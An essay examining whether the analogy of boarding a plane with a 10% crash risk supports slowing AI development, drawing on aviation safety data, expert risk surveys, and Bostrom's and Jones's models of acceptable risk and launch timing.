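Suppose Harris was right that half of all AI researchers give at least a 10% chance of extinction from AI. Whether that is a reason to slow down would still depend on how much building AI resembles boarding a plane. The two differ in several ways, and some of the differences strengthen the argument for slowing down.

### What the 10% rests on

Flying is extremely safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT found one death per 13.7 million passenger boardings worldwide in 2018–2022, down from one per 350,000 in 1968–1977 (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). In the safer two of their three groups of countries, the 2018–2022 figure was about one per 80 million. A plane with a 10% chance of killing you would be about 1.4 million times as dangerous as the average flight in 2018–2022, and 35,000 times as dangerous as one in 1968–1977.

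Aircraft makers also have to meet safety limits before anyone boards. According to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, any failure condition that would kill several people must have a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour, and no single failure may cause such a condition.

Estimates of AI risk have no such basis. The day after the essay by Harari and colleagues appeared, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) called its opening comparison "wildly misleading". He argued that flight safety rests on well-understood physics, mechanics and data, whereas the AI figures were "just made-up numbers". Sundin compared questioning the researchers to asking the Wright brothers, when they first flew, how dangerous a jumbo jet would be. People in 1903 could imagine such a plane, but nobody knew how to build one.

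Sundin's objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog that by September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He also wrote that Anthropic was producing 80% of its code with its own coding tool. Superintelligence still doesn't exist, but researchers have now seen much more of what might lead to it. And if someone had invited all of humanity aboard a jumbo jet in 1903, the Wright brothers' ignorance would have been an excellent reason to refuse.

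The complaint about made-up numbers returned in September 2026, after Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that stating a probability implies expertise and evidence that don't exist. During the COVID pandemic, epidemiologists could study populations and compare earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and thinks people should explain them without giving a probability.

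The software engineer Bryan Cantrill also objected to the missing explanation. In *The contagion of fear*, which Willison quotes at length, he complained that Coxon had cited hacking of critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without elaborating, and was an expert on neither. Cantrill thinks the public trusts technical experts, so experts who raise an alarm have to be careful and support it.

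These critics are right that nobody has measured the risk, but it doesn't follow that people should go ahead with building AI. In aviation, the maker must show the FAA that a catastrophic failure is not expected in the working life of all planes of that type. A maker who said it could only guess at the risk wouldn't get a certificate. The lack of data is a good objection to the 10% figure, but it strengthens the case for requiring AI companies to show that their systems are safe.

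Aviation also has an accident record because planes have crashed and other people were alive to investigate. Nobody would be left to compile a similar record of human extinction, so anyone who waits for that kind of evidence before acting will act too late.

Grace calls the survey's numbers rough estimates in the AI Impacts FAQ and says there is little reason to think they are highly reliable. But a government choosing between rushing a technology and regulating it is already betting on a guess about benefits and harms. She thinks the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than the government's unacknowledged ones. The survey's answers also disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. She suggests that urgent, more dedicated analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

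This is also a partial answer to Gold. A warning of "serious risk" could mean one in ten or one in ten million, and a passenger would treat those very differently. Giving a rough number at least makes clear which of the two the speaker means.

Giansiracusa also argued that airlines gain nothing by telling you that flying is risky, while AI experts benefit when people think AI is more powerful than it is. This is a stronger reason to doubt a chief executive's p(doom) than to doubt answers to an anonymous survey. But people who build AI for a living also have a motive to believe their work is safe. Giansiracusa rejected the plane comparison but wrote "Amen to this!!" about the essay's call for safety checks like those for new medicines.

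### From half the engineers to one passenger

A passenger who knows only that half the engineers say "at least 10%" can't tell what probability to use. If 50 engineers say 10% and 50 say 0%, the average is 5%, the lowest the claim allows. If the second group says 9% instead, the average is 9.5%.

On the survey's impact question, the median was 5% and the mean was 14%. A passenger who thinks each engineer is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it gives every estimate the same weight. One who suspects the highest answers are careless might prefer the median, which doesn't depend on how extreme those answers are. Neither corrects for mistakes the engineers share, and asking more engineers won't help much if they all learned from the same faulty manual.

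For an ordinary flight, it makes no difference which estimate you use. You would stay home at 14%, at 5% and even at 1%, which is 137,000 times the actual risk of boarding. Superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and a plane with that chance of crashing would be about 52,000 times as dangerous as a real one. Someone who wants to defend boarding therefore has to show that this trip is worth much more than an ordinary flight, because a lower expert estimate isn't enough.

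### What the passenger stands to gain

Let a crash be worth 0, staying home S and arriving safely B. If the chance of a crash is p, boarding is worth (1 − p)B on average. That beats staying home when

(1 − p)B > S, or p < 1 − S/B

Suppose a holiday makes your life slightly better, so that staying is worth S = 100 and arriving is worth B = 101. The highest risk worth taking is then 1 − 100/101, or about 1%. For someone fleeing a war, S might be 50 and B might be 100, which raises the limit to 50%. The answer to the boarding question seems obvious because people imagine a trip like the holiday. A 10% risk is worth taking only if arriving is worth at least about 11% more than staying.

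A patient with a fatal illness might well accept a 10% risk from a drug, although Axios wrote that almost nobody would tolerate that risk from "a plane, a drug or a nuclear ...".

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery for someone who will otherwise die. He is arguing against a comparison with Russian roulette, but his point applies equally to the plane. Forgoing superintelligence isn't safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might save some of them by curing diseases and reversing aging.

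His simplest calculation applies the boarding rule to years of life. Without superintelligence, people have an average of about 40 years left. If superintelligence permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have an average of about 1,400. The highest acceptable risk of killing everyone is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The argument also works with a much smaller gain. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. By this measure, a 10% risk is worth taking if success adds more than about four and a half years to the average life. The gain doesn't have to be certain either. If only a quarter of successful launches led to 1,400-year lives and the rest changed nothing, the limit would still be about 89%.

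However, a gamble that raises average life expectancy isn't always worth taking. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. When he allows for this caution, the best launch date generally moves later.

The surgery comparison also has a problem with consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation, but a few AI companies would be imposing the risk on everyone, including people who feel fine. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ. If success adds 20 years of life, the highest risk of death someone could accept without lowering their life expectancy is 80% if they have five years left and 25% if they have 60.

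In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a paper with the same title as Harris and Raskin's talk, the economist Charles Jones considers wealth as well as lifespan. He starts with an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being (log utility), the best policy is to run the AI for 40 years. People would end up 55 times richer if they survived, but there would be a 1-in-3 chance that nobody did. If the annual risk is 2%, the best policy is not to use the AI at all. Jones describes both annual risks as "completely made up".

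In his second model, AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. The highest risk worth taking is

1 − U(no AI)/U(AI)

where U is total well-being in each case. This is the boarding rule again, with well-being in place of S and B. The answer depends heavily on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
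|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01, close to log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth can't compensate for much risk. Longer life can compensate for more because, as Jones puts it, reductions in mortality are "in the same units" as existential risk. At either value, people facing a 10% risk should refuse an AI that only makes them rich but accept one that also raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Whether AI would greatly extend people's lives then matters more than whether the risk is 5% or 14%.

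The plane analogy's greatest weakness is that it leaves out the possible benefits of AI. Even if nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, you can't conclude that nobody should build AI without judging how much good it could do.

### Taking a later flight

Both Bostrom's 97% and Jones's limits come from comparing AI now with no AI ever, but Harris and Raskin were asking for a slower release. Suppose staying home (S) is worth 50, arriving safely (B) is worth 100, and the risk of a crash is 10%. Boarding now is worth 90, much more than staying home. But if waiting for the next flight lowers the value of arriving to 99 and halves the risk, the later flight is worth 0.95 × 99, or about 94, so the passenger should wait.

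Bostrom agrees that waiting can be better than launching immediately. In his models of timing, a low initial risk usually favors an immediate launch, and higher risks favor a delay that is typically under ten years. If the risk is extremely high and safety research achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch. Under many assumptions, he favors getting to advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secrecy or into the military, or become a permanent ban.

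Bostrom's basic model gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year before launch. On that assumption, a year's delay has to cut a 10% risk to about 7.7% to be worthwhile for people alive today. But about 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. At that rate, the risk would have to fall only to about 9.3%. Deaths are concentrated among older people, so a population with an average of 40 years left loses far fewer than one in 40 of its members in the next year. Short delays therefore lead to fewer deaths than the basic model implies.

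Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now, and says he is leaving future generations for later work. A catastrophe would prevent those generations from ever existing. Suppose they would otherwise exist with or without superintelligence, and their lives are worth F years for each person alive today. The limit becomes

1 − (40 + F)/(1,400 + F)

If F is 12,200, the limit falls from 97% to 10%, and it keeps falling as F grows.

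Jones finds the same effect when AI brings only wealth. As he gives the future more weight, the tolerated risk falls towards zero. But when AI also halves the death rate, the tolerated risk can rise above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. That result still depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. Most future generations would lose little if superintelligence arrived a few decades late, but they would lose everything in a catastrophe. Bostrom cites his own 2003 work, which showed that even very long delays can be best for humanity's long-term future if they reduce the risk.

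In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of Bostrom's approach replied that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might exist in future millennia. This describes politics fairly, but it doesn't show that voters and governments are right. Anyone who cares about future generations has a strong reason to take the later flight.

### Nobody can get off

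People can avoid the risk of a plane crash by not boarding, but they can't avoid an AI catastrophe by refusing to use AI. This strengthens the moral objection to building AI, because developers are imposing the risk on everyone else. Aviation rules already address a smaller version of this problem, since the FAA tells aircraft makers to account for dangers to ground crew, who aren't aboard. If an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, all people are exposed to the risk in the same way, whether or not they use AI.

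The same difference makes individual refusal less useful. An AI company may believe that if it stops, a rival will launch anyway. Suppose a safe launch is worth 100 to everyone, a disaster is worth 0, and a world where nobody launches is worth 95. If a rival is about to launch with a 10% risk of disaster, the expected value of holding back is only 90. A company that could launch first with a 9% risk would raise the expected value to 91, so it launches. Every company may reason this way, although all of them would prefer that nobody launched.

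Stuart Russell, a computer scientist quoted in If Anyone Builds It, called AI development "a race towards the edge of a cliff". He considered it worse than the Cold War race to build larger nuclear bombs, because even chief executives in the AI race have said that the winner could well cause human extinction.

Some of the people building AI have asked for help with this problem. In July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Willison. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

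In September, Pachocki said that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defenses against other AI. If he is right, declining to build AI, unlike declining to board a plane, becomes more dangerous as others go ahead. But he also said that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes. The fear of rivals weakens the case for one company stopping alone, but it is also a reason for an agreement that covers all of them.

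### How long the flight lasts

A flight is over within hours, but the survey question behind the 10% set no time limit for the catastrophe. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over a century, the chance of catastrophe each year would be about one in 950. That is roughly the risk of taking 40 average flights every day, but it is still well below the yearly chance that an average person dies of something else. Many people alive today would die of old age before the catastrophe happened.

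This makes the analogy much weaker as an appeal to personal fear. It matters less for Hubinger's estimate, because a 10% risk within a decade is just over 1% a year, which is higher than the world's current death rate from all causes.

The longer timescale also gives people a chance to act. AI companies release one system after another and could test each before building the next, whereas passengers can't redesign a plane in midair. Bostrom notes that there may be no single moment when anyone launches superintelligence, only a gradual series of advances and deployments. Boarding is then a misleading picture of the decision, but the gradual process strengthens the case for safety checks along the way. Surviving one AI system doesn't end the danger the way landing safely does, because people still have to survive the next, more capable system.
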